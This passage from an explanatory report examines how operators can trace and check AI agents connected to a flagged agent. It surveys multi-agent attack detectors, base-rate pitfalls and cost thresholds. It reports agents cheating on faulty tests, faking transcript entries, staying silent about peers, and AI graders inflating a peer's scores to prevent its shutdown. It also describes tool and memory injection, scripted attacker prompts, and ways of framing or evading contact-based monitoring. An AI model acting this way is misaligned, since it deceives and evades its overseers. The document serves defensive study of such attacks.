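The same idea could help rank the purchasing agent's twenty readers. Suppose agents read price notes on 99 days out of 100 but approve payments based on them on only one day in 100. A simple measure of surprise, though not NoDoze's exact formula, is log₂(1/frequency). It gives reading a note a score of 0.014 and approving a payment a score of 6.6. The payment would count more than 450 times as much, and the agent that approved it would go to the top of the list.

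Rarity can be a misleading sign of misbehaviour. A legitimate new task looks rare on its first day, and an attacker can stick to ordinary-looking steps. Misbehaviour also stops being rare once it spreads. At the height of the July attack, comparing the agents on OpenAI's message board with one another would have made the few that didn't take part look odd. The operator should therefore compare agents' behaviour with records from before the incident.

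Methods based on dependency graphs can also be slow, taking over a minute per alert, according to *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024). At that pace, checking the invented company's 140 flags one after another would take more than two hours, which is far too long if the number of faulty agents is doubling every seven minutes.

### Which links deserve weight

Links are most informative when they are unusual or hard to create. Friendship with a real person was good evidence that an account was genuine until attackers could buy it for a few cents. Among agents, posting to a shared board takes almost no effort, and an attacker can message a sound agent just to make it look suspicious. Accepting a task that comes with payment rights, or copying another agent's text into standing instructions, is rarer and so deserves more weight.

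These methods also need many known cases. Symantec had a large database of files that experts had labelled, and SybilRank started from many accounts known to be real. An operator with one flag has only one starting point, and that flag may well be false. A random walk from it would rank the other agents only by how they are linked, so it would add little to a plain list of counterparties. The operator can get more known cases by reviewing a few agents thoroughly. Finding that some are sound also helps, since clearing the reporting agent was enough to change how the scheduling agent looked.

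Contact with a suspected agent works best as evidence when the operator also has independent evidence about each agent. Weber and colleagues' random forest did well when it used neighbours' features as well as the transaction's own, and Polonium worked better when a computer's reputation did not depend on its files alone. The operator should also record where each suspicion came from. If three of a reader's counterparties are under suspicion only because the purchasing agent was flagged, they add no further evidence against that reader.

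## Detectors built for networks of AI agents

An operator with one doubtful flag has too few known cases to train a detector. Since 2025, researchers have avoided this problem by staging attacks on groups of language-model agents, so they know which agents are bad.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that later detectors followed. After each round of discussion, the system converts every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A graph network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it receives messages from, then estimates the chance that the agent is an attacker. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags, so that agent can still receive messages but not send them. Wang and colleagues trained the system on groups of eight agents and tested it on groups of 20 to 80. In a group of 65, it reduced the share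 of agents giving malicious or wrong answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

Cutting links only prevents further spread, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has usually compromised other agents by the time the system finds it. In tests where attackers passed on instructions hidden in a tool's output to agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. In a chain of agents, it succeeded 29% of the time with G-Safeguard and 21% without it.

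Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, train a network without labelled examples of attackers. It learns to compress and rebuild the record of a discussion, round by round. An agent counts as unusual if the network rebuilds its messages or links badly, and GUARDIAN removes the most unusual agent before the next round. Most tests used four agents, and when the researchers tested corrupted agents, they corrupted one of the group. In one example, GUARDIAN removed the attacker and then an agent that had made an honest mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer.

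GUARDIAN's reported detection rate ranges from 67% to 95%. This rate is the share of removed agents that had gone wrong, with more weight on early rounds. It is therefore closer to precision than to sensitivity, and it depends heavily on how common bad agents are. Picking one of four agents at random would find a single attacker 25% of the time.

### Attackers and the agents they convert

A different team, Zhou and colleagues, built INFA-GUARD, which tests for attackers and for the "infected" agents they have converted. An agent counts as converted if it first answered correctly but later gave the attacker's answer.

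The team's "guilt-by-association principle" rests on an inequality. If a bad neighbour is any neighbour that is an attacker or a converted agent, then

P(converted | has a bad neighbour) ≥ P(converted).

The proof is short. A bad idea has to arrive from a neighbour, so an agent with no bad neighbours can't be converted. All conversions therefore happen among agents that have one, which means

P(converted) = P(converted | has a bad neighbour) × P(has a bad neighbour).

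The last term can't exceed 1, so the inequality follows.

This shows that contact never lowers the risk, but it doesn't show how high the risk is. In the invented company of 10,000 agents, where 0.5% are misbehaving and each agent has 20 contacts, about 9.5% of agents have at least one bad contact. If contact passes on a fault 10% of the time, learning that an agent has a bad contact raises its estimated risk of conversion from 1.0% to 10.4%. If contact passes on a fault 1% of the time, the estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1.0%. The inequality holds in both cases, but only the first gives the operator much reason to act.

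The equation also shows that contact is less informative when bad neighbours are more common, because having one multiplies an agent's risk by 1/P(has a bad neighbour). If every agent has a bad neighbour, the two sides of the inequality are equal and contact is uninformative. This happens in small, busy groups. In an example that Yan and colleagues published for their system, PropGuard, one attacker in a group of eight could message all the others.

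The proof also assumes that agents go wrong only through contact and that the neighbour is known to be bad, but an operator with a single flag can't rely on either assumption.

INFA-GUARD considers an agent's neighbours when deciding whether to flag it. If it flags an agent as converted but has flagged none of that agent's neighbours, it clears the agent when the nearest known attacker is more than two hops away and the agent's risk score isn't rising. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour, on the assumption that a culprit was missed. It also flags the most suspicious neighbour when an apparently sound agent's score rises quickly. This can expose a hidden attacker, but it also lets one false alarm produce another.

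Zhou and colleagues found that leaving converted agents in place raised the success of attacks through memory by 11% after three rounds, compared with 30% for attacks through tools.

INFA-GUARD treats attackers and converted agents differently because they have different faults. An attacker's instructions will keep producing bad messages, so INFA-GUARD replaces the attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one, including that agent's role, memory and tools. A converted agent still has sound instructions, so INFA-GUARD has a language model rewrite its reply, on the assumption that the agent will recover once good information outweighs bad. All links between agents stay in place so the network can keep working.

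Replacement was easy in these tests because every agent in a group was working on the same problem. A company couldn't replace its purchasing agent with a copy of its scheduling agent. The rewriting step also instructs GPT-4o to remove malicious content and give the correct answer. The agents in half of the main tests ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so some of the improvement may come from a better model answering the question.

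INFA-GUARD also worked in larger groups without retraining. After three rounds, it cut attack success from 20.9% to 9.1% among 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% among 50. Zhou and colleagues describe the group of 50 as "self-healing" because attack success fell from 10.2% after the first round to 9.2% after the third, a drop equivalent to half an agent.

### Searching outward and repairing the source

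PropGuard does more work to choose which contacts to examine. It treats each agent in each round as a separate entry, so the same agent can be suspect in the third round but not in the first. It first gives every entry a low-compute risk score based on the agent's replies and links. Starting from each of the three highest-scoring entries, a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B) reads the nearby messages, memory and tool outputs, and either adds one neighbouring entry to the suspect group or stops.

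Yan and colleagues trained this search with a reward of the form

reward = *a* × F1 + *b* × Σ(*p* − *γ*),

where *a* and *b* are weights, *p* is an entry's risk score, *γ* is the fixed cost of adding it, and the sum covers every entry in the suspect group. If *γ* were 0.5, adding an entry with a score of 0.2 would lower the sum by 0.3, and adding one with a score of 0.9 would raise it by 0.4.

The F1 term, which measures how well the group matches the true spread of the attack, has more influence. It penalises misses slightly more than extra suspects. If four entries are bad, finding all four plus one innocent entry gives an F1 of 0.89, while finding only three gives 0.86. The search model's written instructions include the same preference: "It is worse to miss a compromised node than to include a benign ..." They also describe an agent as "very likely" to have been influenced if it received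 a message from a compromised agent in the previous round.

This low bar is reasonable for a search because joining the suspect group has no consequences by itself. A second model then checks each entry and decides whether it is harmful and where the harm entered. Harmful entries with no harmful entry before them count as sources. PropGuard repairs only these sources, for example by deleting false passages from an agent's memory or discarding a corrupted tool output. It then replays everything that followed, in order, so that downstream agents reach new answers from clean information.

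Across five kinds of attack and four network layouts, attack success ranged from 23% to 56% without a defence and from 5% to 21% with PropGuard. Yan and colleagues also replaced PropGuard's trained search with simpler rules, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows attack success in randomly linked groups.

| How the system chose entries to examine | Misleading arguments on common-sense questions | Attack through a tool | Attack through memory |
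|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.3% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| Nearest contacts first | 33.7% | 27.3% | 30.0% |
| Highest risk scores, wherever they were | 31.0% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Riskiest contact at each step | 27.3% | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| Trained search | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

This is the most direct comparison so far of the three policies for the purchasing agent's twenty readers. Following contacts regardless of risk did slightly worse than picking the most suspicious entries regardless of contact, and using contact and risk together did better than either. The comparison is imperfect because the risk scores already include some information about each agent's neighbours, and a system with time to examine every contact would have missed less.

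The search can recover from a bad start, as it did in one of Yan and colleagues' examples. Eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and three of them, the attackers, had false passages in their memory. By the third round, the lightweight scorer had given its highest scores, 0.989 to 0.998, to three honest agents, while the attackers scored 0.82 to 0.84. Two of those honest agents had answered correctly in every round. Starting from the three honest agents, the search still reached all three attackers, but by then its suspect group held 20 of the 24 entries. The checker cleared four, and PropGuard then repaired the three attackers and one honest agent. After the replay, all eight agents answered correctly.

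The mistaken repair did no damage because it replaced one correct answer with another. In a company, the same mistake could erase legitimate work. Replay can give the purchasing agent's readers a corrected note, but it can't reverse a payment that one of them has already approved.

### Checking messages before delivery

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAIGuard* against waiting until agents have acted, because finding the culprit afterwards can't recover leaked data. They also warn that isolating agents disrupts the group, especially when the suspect has a central role. SAIGuard holds each message while a graph network estimates how it would change the recipient and the whole group. If the change looks too unusual, the system blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it, but lets the sender keep working.

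A small pilot test with six agents led Shi and colleagues to look at the group as a whole. An attack through a tool shifted no single agent's state by more than 3%, but it shifted the group's combined state by 52%. A monitor that checked each agent separately might have missed the attack.

Holding the purchasing agent's outgoing messages would be milder than pausing twenty readers, and it could stop a bad instruction before the payment. But every false alarm would delay legitimate work, so the system's value depends on how often false alarms occur.

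### Old models, small groups and planted attackers

All these results come from staged attacks, mostly on models that are well out of date. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for every agent, and Zhou and colleagues used it alongside Qwen3-235B. Wang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Current agents may resist crude persuasion better, but they do longer jobs with more powerful tools, which none of these tests covers.

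Attackers were also far more common than they would be in a normal company. They made up one in four agents in GUARDIAN's main tests of corrupted agents and three in eight in PropGuard's published examples. The researchers planted them, often with instructions that made them conspicuous. On mathematics questions, G-Safeguard's attackers were told to "negate the answers of other agents, even if their answers are correct". INFA-GUARD's tests reused G-Safeguard's instructions, and PropGuard's tests followed INFA-GUARD's. The results therefore mostly show that these three systems can recognise one family of scripted attackers. A hijacked purchasing agent that behaves normally except for one email would be harder to spot.

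Attack success is also a rough measure. It counts wrong answers as well as malicious ones, so an agent that makes an ordinary mistake can be counted as a victim of the attack.

The results also depend on who runs the test. Three of the papers tested tool-based attacks on groups of randomly linked GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows attack success after three rounds.

| Defence | Test by Wang and colleagues | Test by Zhou and colleagues | Test by Yan and colleagues |
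|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 67.5% | 48.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 3.3% | 13.1% | 25.3% |
| INFA-GUARD | not tested | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| PropGuard | not tested | not tested | 7.3% |

G-Safeguard cut attack success by 87% in its developers' test but by 48% in Yan and colleagues' test. INFA-GUARD's reduction likewise fell from 97% to 63%. The set-ups differed, as the results without a defence show, so the gaps don't mean that anyone tested unfairly. PropGuard's figures come only from its developers, so an operator should expect them to be lower in other tests too.

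### What a score means when attackers are rare

The papers on G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN, INFA-GUARD and PropGuard, including their appendices, do not report how often these systems flag agents in a group with no attacker. This is a serious gap for operators, because most of a company's groups will have no attacker most of the time.

Some detectors will inevitably raise false alarms in such groups. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) always labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. If the company's 10,000 agents worked in 1,250 teams of eight, flagging three agents in each team would produce 3,750 flags. Only 50 agents are misbehaving, so at most 1.3% of the flags could be right, even if the detector ranked every team perfectly. Removing the most unusual agent from each team, as GUARDIAN does, would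 remove 1,250 agents in the first round, and at least 96% of them would be sound. PropGuard also starts with three suspects every time, but its checker can clear them all, so its precision depends on how often the checker is wrong.

Accuracy figures are no more reassuring. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in a test where agents played different roles. But if only 0.5% of agents misbehave, a detector that never flags anyone is 99.5% accurate. If a detector classified 80% of attackers and 80% of sound agents correctly, and three in every eight agents were attackers, 71% of its flags would be right. In the company, the same detector would catch 40 misbehaving agents and wrongly flag 1,990 sound ones, so only 2% of its flags would be right.

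The meaning of an individual risk score also depends on the base rate of attackers. If a detector learned from groups in which three of every eight agents were attackers, and its scores were accurate probabilities for such groups, Bayes' rule can adjust those scores for the company's base rate.

| Score where 3 in 8 agents are attackers | Chance that the agent is bad where 0.5% are |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
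| 90% | 7% |
| 99% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

If an operator paused every agent scoring above 90%, most of the paused agents could therefore be sound. In the light-fixtures example, an honest agent scored 99.8%, so even the highest scores aren't safe to act on by themselves.

Training on normal behaviour avoids part of this problem. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlindGuard* that labelled examples are hard to collect because real attacks are rare and camouflaged. They train their detector on ordinary conversations and create artificial suspects by adding random noise to the numerical representations of some agents' messages. A detector trained this way still needs a threshold for how unusual behaviour must be to count as suspicious.

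Shi and colleagues set SAIGuard's threshold from harmless runs:

threshold = median error + *k* × 1.4826 × typical distance from the median.

The constant 1.4826 makes the typical distance comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve. With *k* = 3, for example, a harmless message would push a given agent's score over the threshold about 0.13% of the time. But SAIGuard flags a message if any agent's score crosses the threshold, so in a group of 20 the chance of a false alarm would be about 2.7% if the scores were independent. Real errors may not follow a bell curve, so an operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate instead of relying on the formula.

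That measurement needn't require a large test. A detector with 80% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate of about 0.4% for half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 0.5%. If it checked about 750 sound agents and flagged none, the operator could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.4%. This would take 94 clean groups of eight, or more if agents in the same group tend to trigger false alarms together.

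## How agents, attackers and users react when contact brings suspicion

The attackers in those staged tests mostly followed a fixed script. In a real company, people and agents would adjust once they knew that contact with a flagged agent leads to restrictions. Attackers and users can read about the rule or notice its effects, and an AI agent can learn of it from its instructions or from other agents. If restricted agents finish fewer tasks and so earn less reward, training can also teach an agent to avoid being restricted.

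### Framing by contact

The simplest way to exploit the rule is to contact innocent agents on purpose. This happened to cryptocurrency users in August 2022, after the US Treasury imposed sanctions barring Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools users' coins to hide where they came from. Somebody then used Tornado Cash to send 0.1 ether each to the wallets of well-known people, including the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon. The security firm PeckShield counted more than 600 recipients, according to BlockTempo's *Over 600 addresses received 0.1 ETH from Tornado Cash*. ForkLog's *Aave blocks Justin Sun's wallet amid Tornado Cash sanctions* reports that Aave, a lending service, locked out Sun, the founder of the Tron network, because he had received one of these payments, which he had not asked for and could not refuse.

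Aave soon began letting people back in. One of them, Anthony Sassano, had only complained in public, which works best for somebody with a large following. The Treasury responded by easing enforcement. According to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*, the ban still technically covered unsolicited payments, and recipients had to report them, but the Treasury would not prioritize pursuing people who reported late.

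Framing 600 wallets cost about $115,000 at the exchange rate in Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash 'Dust Attack'*. Framing AI agents would cost almost nothing. Suppose an attacker controls one agent in the invented company of 10,000 agents and has used it to corrupt two of its 20 counterparties. Before setting off the monitor, the attacker has the agent send a harmless greeting to 980 other agents. An operator who then pauses every counterparty stops a tenth of the company's agents, all but two of them innocent. An operator who checks the counterparties in random order needs about 334 checks on average to find the first corrupted agent, up from seven without the greetings.

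The operator can't simply ignore unsolicited messages, because reading a message can change an agent, whereas receiving a coin doesn't change its owner. But the operator can check whether the agent read the message and what it did next. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put agents in teams with a scripted teammate that posted in a shared chat. Agents had to open the chat to see the post, and 79% did. None of the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol opened it, so a log of what each agent had read would have shown that none of them had seen the post.

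The operator also needs to know who sent each message. In an experiment by Bau Lab (2026), an agent accepted a person's false claim to be its owner and did what they asked. An attacker who can impersonate an agent can make it appear to have had contacts it never had.

### Avoidance by guilty and innocent agents

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers split large deposits into smaller ones, as *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes. In 1996, regulators also began requiring banks to report anything they find suspicious, and deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it. Attackers can plan around a contact rule with a fixed number of hops, just as launderers do with the $10,000 limit. If suspicion stops at one hop, an attacker can work through a go-between, as Microsoft Research's "onboarding buddy" attack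 did.

The agents in the July incident adapted even to a transcript check that they only imagined the scorer made. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all on a small scale. Agents could hide a contact from investigators in the same way, so recording contacts in the messaging system, where agents cannot alter them, is safer than relying on each agent's own transcript.

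Random checks also help, because agents can't avoid them by choosing different partners. If the operator reviews 2% of agents each day regardless of their contacts, a single misbehaving agent has a 45% chance of being reviewed within 30 days. Agents that run on the same model may all find the same way around the rule, which makes them easier to catch as a group. If 50 agents use the same hidden route, the first day's reviews have a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

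Innocent parties avoid contact too. Aave and similar services locked out customers who had done nothing wrong because, according to Kitco's *Tornado Cash saga escalates as popular influencers get banned* (2022), they wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. A purchasing agent might likewise stop using the cheapest supplier after one doubtful flag, though this is still a guess about how AI agents would behave.

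Agents that avoided contact to escape suspicion would lose good influences as well as bad ones. Ozer and colleagues gave each agent a coding task with a faulty test, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. When a scripted teammate said nothing in the chat, 63% of agents cheated. When the teammate said it had cheated, 66% did, and when it said it had left the test failing and explained why, 56% did. Agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro were much easier to sway: 78% cheated after silence, 98% after the message about cheating and 45% after the honest message. In a smaller trial with teams of mixed models, however, the honest message did not reduce cheating.

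### Silence

An agent that reports a peer reveals that it had contact with that peer. If contact brings restrictions, an agent that reports or investigates a peer becomes a suspect itself.

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes 100 agents assigned to prove mathematical conjectures, one of which found a way to trick the proof checker. Fake proofs spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. Other agents examined the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints without human prompting. One refused to prove anything more until somebody restored the contest's integrity. A rule that restricted every agent in contact with the cheats would have restricted these agents too. Their complaints had no effect during the run because nobody was reading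 the channel that received them.

Many agents were less forthcoming in Ozer and colleagues' experiment, where only 29% of those whose teammate had confessed to cheating mentioned it in their final report. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat raised this only to 31%, and the difference could be due to chance. The model mattered far more, as agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the teammate between 87% and 97% of the time, while those running the other five models did so at most 20% of the time.

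The two Claude models also never cheated, whereas about 77% or more of the agents on each of the other models cheated in teams where the teammate confessed. An agent that has cheated has something to lose by drawing attention to cheating. But developers trained the models differently, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the confession, so the experiment doesn't show that having cheated stopped any agent from reporting. Reporting also carried no penalty, so reporting rates could be lower under a rule that restricts the reporter.

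Training can make agents stay silent even without any threat. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. During training, they periodically tested it in a scenario based on the July incident, in which they note that no agent alerted a human. Other agents pressed the model's agents to join a cyberattack. The model's agents never joined, but the share of runs in which one of them told the evaluation staff fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. For most of that time, they still considered raising the alarm in nearly every run.

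Reporting also collapsed in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. It fell in a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, but then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. If they are right, penalising agents that report would reduce reporting further.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes took harmful steps to protect another model without being asked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes AI graders that inflated a weak peer's scores to save it from shutdown. This is a problem for any operator who asks one agent to assess another. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding from AI supervisors which model they are judging.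 An operator could do this and still trace contacts by replacing each agent's name with a random label.

To encourage reporting, the operator could promise not to hold against an agent any contact it reveals by reporting a peer. The promise should cover only the contact, since otherwise a misbehaving agent could clear itself by reporting another. Companies have a similar reason to stay silent, because a supplier that admits an intruder hijacked its agent may lose orders from every customer with a contact rule.

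### Overload

Fear of missing something can have the opposite effect and lead people to report everything. Takáts's model of money-laundering reports shows how this destroys their value. In the model, a bank sees a signal that a transaction is either suspicious or clean, and the signal is right with probability *δ*. If a share *α* of transactions are laundering, the chance that a clean-looking one is laundering is

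*β*₀ = *α*(1 − *δ*) / (*α*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*δ*).

The bank pays a fine *F* if it fails to report a transaction that investigators later prove was laundering. It pays nothing for a needless report except the cost *c* of filing it. If investigators would uncover an unreported case with probability *I*₀, the bank saves money by reporting even clean-looking transactions once

*β*₀ × *I*₀ × *F* > *c*.

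Suppose 1% of a bank's transactions are laundering and its signal for detecting them is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, 8.3% of its reports are right. Suppose also that each report costs $10 and that investigators would uncover 5% of unreported cases. If the fine for each uncovered case is above about $178,000, the bank saves money by reporting every transaction. Then only 1% of its reports are right, and they don't help investigators tell which transactions are laundering. A manager who could lose their job over one missed counterparty, but faces no penalty for needless checks, has the same reason to escalate for all twenty of the purchasing agent's readers.

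American data fit this account. Takáts found that banks' annual reports of suspicious activity grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while fines rose steeply. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Investigators' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks, so the data don't prove that excess reports caused the decline.

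Pressure to report can also do good. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which fines improve enforcement until they become too high.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a small fee for each report. In the example, doubling the cost of a report would double the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything. An operator could get a similar effect by giving each team a limited number of escalations per week. This limit matters most if every report triggers checks on further agents, because false flags can then lead to more false flags. In Takáts's model, the bank can only report or stay silent, but a team that escalates can also attach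 the message that worried it and a risk score, so that reviewers know where to start.

### The people behind the agents

A needless check mostly wastes the company's time when one company owns all the agents, but it burdens other people when the agents act for different users. Reading an agent's logs can mean reading its user's letters, prices or medical appointments, and pausing the agent delays that user's work. In the invented company, an operator would have to review about 140 counterparties that had passed the monitor to find one that was misbehaving. If each agent served a different person, the operator would look through the private affairs of about 139 people whose agents had done nothing wrong.

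In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a person's "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not by itself justify a search. Police had a warrant to search a tavern because they had reason to believe that the bartender would have heroin for sale. They also searched a customer, Ventura Ybarra, and found heroin on him. The court ruled that the police had lacked probable cause, the level of evidence the search required, because they did not recognise Ybarra, he had done nothing suspicious, and the warrant application had not said that customers bought drugs there.

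The court judged the search by what the police knew beforehand, so finding heroin did not justify it. An operator should be just as wary of defending a broad search by pointing to what it eventually caught. The kind of link also matters. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the court upheld the arrest of a passenger after police found cocaine in a car, partly because people who share a car are more likely to be acting together than customers in a bar. By that reasoning, an operator has better grounds to search an agent that took on half of a flagged agent's job than one that read the same notice board.

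In 2013, Chicago's police used something closer to a contact graph to draw up a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. Each person's score counted how often police had arrested them together with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a person. The model was meant to predict murder victims, not killers. Senior officers then adjusted the list using other intelligence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated it for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

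Over the following year, the 17,754 people who had at least one such link but were not on the list were about twelve times as likely to be murdered as other people with an arrest record. But only 64 of them, or 0.4%, were killed. Three of the city's 405 murder victims were on the list.

Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and most told their officers to contact the people on the list. Those people were about 50% more likely than similar people off the list to have a recorded encounter with the police. They were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on only nine arrested people from the list, and Saunders and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. The police told them that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, even though it was a list of possible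 victims.

The programme grew anyway, and one later version scored 398,684 people, according to Filter, before the police ended it in November 2019. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that scores appeared in arrest records and helped police choose targets for raids. The developers said that later versions predicted better, but Saunders and colleagues evaluated only the first. An operator's list of counterparties could also be put to new uses. For example, an operator could make the list for rereading logs and later use it to decide which agents can make payments. Giving each entry an expiry date and a stated purpose would make that less likely.

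### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Neither case transfers directly to agents that belong to one operator. The constitutional limit in Ybarra's case applies to governments, and a company generally needs no warrant to read the logs of software it runs. An agent paused by mistake can resume without an arrest record or a frightened family. The operator can also read what two agents said to each other, whereas the Chicago model only had data on whether police had arrested two people together. Saunders and colleagues note that false alarms matter less when the response is mild and inexpensive, and more as it becomes invasive. A broad but mild check of twenty agents working for one company may therefore be reasonable where a search of twenty people would not be.

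Reviewing an agent's logs can intrude on an employee's privacy even when the company owns the agent. An employee's assistant may hold messages from the employee's doctor, for example. A monitor could limit the exposure by searching the logs for the suspect text and showing a reviewer only the matching passages.

The operator has less power over a supplier's agent. It can ask the supplier to search its own logs and share only the result, which protects the supplier's other customers. But a supplier that expects to lose orders over a problem has a reason not to report one. The operator can still protect itself, for instance by having a person confirm new bank details by phone before the purchasing agent pays an invoice. This delays payment by a day but doesn't require anyone to read the supplier's files.

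## Choosing how closely to check a counterparty

A phone call to confirm bank details delays a payment by a day and can save thousands of dollars. Comparing the delay from a check with the loss it could prevent can also help decide how closely to check each of the purchasing agent's twenty readers.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an agent is misbehaving, *L* the loss it would cause if nobody intervened, *e* the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and *c* the cost of the measure, including any work it interrupts. The measure is worth taking when

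*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*,

which means that the risk *p* must be higher than *c* / (*eL*).

Suppose the invented company of 10,000 agents would lose $1,000 to a misbehaving agent. An automatic reread, in which a model rereads the agent's recent logs, costs $0.50 and prevents 80% of the loss, so it is worth doing if the chance that the agent is misbehaving is above 0.06%. In a deep review, a stronger model reads everything the agent had in its context and a person checks the findings. This costs $4, and if it also prevents 80% of the loss, it is worth doing when that chance is above 0.5%. Pausing the agent costs $100 in lost work and prevents 90% of the loss, so it is worth doing when the chance is above 11%.

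An agent that has passed the monitor and has no known link to a flagged agent has a 0.1% risk of misbehaving. That is high enough to justify rereading its logs, so the operator should reread every agent's logs. An agent that has passed the monitor but interacted directly with a flagged agent has a 0.7% risk, which also justifies a deep review. An agent two hops away has a 0.16% risk, which is too low to justify one. The operator should pause only the flagged agent, whose risk is 29%.

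Each threshold is calculated as if its measure were the only one taken. If the reread has already prevented 80% of the loss, the deep review can prevent only part of the remaining 20%, and its threshold rises to 2.5%. A reread by a model much like the monitor would leave more for the review to find, because the two would miss some of the same misbehavior. With the error correlation of 0.39 used earlier, the reread would catch only 49% of the misbehaving counterparties that the monitor had passed, and the review's threshold would be about 1%. A counterparty's risk reaches that level only after a reviewer confirms the original flag, which raises the risk to 2.3%.

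Reviewing the flagged agent first is also cheaper. Reviewing it together with its 20 counterparties costs $84. Reviewing it first, and the counterparties only if the flag proves right, costs about $27 on average.

How closely to check a counterparty also depends on how easily the fault spreads. If contact passes it on less than about 7% of the time, a deep review of direct counterparties isn't worth doing, even as the only measure. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, ideas that agents kept in their standing instructions spread in 55% of meetings. If the fault spread at that rate, a counterparty's risk would be 20% after a reviewer had confirmed the flag, and a pause would be justified.

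These figures all assume that the monitor checked the counterparty. *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on OpenAI's models, explains that OpenAI's monitoring system covers one of the company's programming interfaces but not another, Chat Completions. An agent that uses Chat Completions has no flags from this system because the system never checked it. If no other monitor has checked that agent, its risk as a direct counterparty is 3.4%, not 0.7%.

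### Larger losses and actions nobody can undo

The thresholds fall in proportion as the possible loss rises.

| Measure | Loss of $100 | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reread ($0.50) | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| Deep review ($4) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Pause ($100) | never | 11% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

With $100,000 at stake, pausing is worth the cost even for agents two hops from a flag, whereas with $10,000 at stake, the operator should pause the counterparties of a confirmed flag but not those of an unreviewed one. More than 99% of the company's agents are within two hops of a flag, so an operator who applied the rule one agent at a time would stop nearly the whole company. The rule fails here because it sets the cost of each pause at $100 however many other agents are paused, and because it leaves out cheaper ways to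 prevent the same loss.

A cheaper option is to limit what agents can do. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "least agency", a principle from the software security organisation OWASP that agents should have only as much autonomy as their tasks need. If the company capped its agents' spending so that none could lose more than $100, a pause would never be worth its cost. The reread would still be worthwhile for direct counterparties, at 0.7%, but not for agents without a link to a flag.

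Losses are larger when misbehavior spreads from one agent to others. If one misbehaving agent leads two others to misbehave and each of the three costs $1,000, stopping the first early saves up to $3,000. The threshold for pausing an agent then falls from 11% to 3.7%.

Late checks are less useful when an action can't be reversed. If a payment clears before anyone rereads the log, the reread might prevent 10% of the loss instead of 80%, and the risk needed to justify its cost would rise from 0.06% to 0.5%. A hold delays the action until a person approves it. Suppose a hold on large payments costs $20 per agent and prevents 90% of a $50,000 loss. It is then worth its cost at any risk above 0.04%, so the operator should use it for every agent that can make such payments, whether or not the agent has had contact with a flagged one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners say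 that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent.

### From keeping logs to pausing

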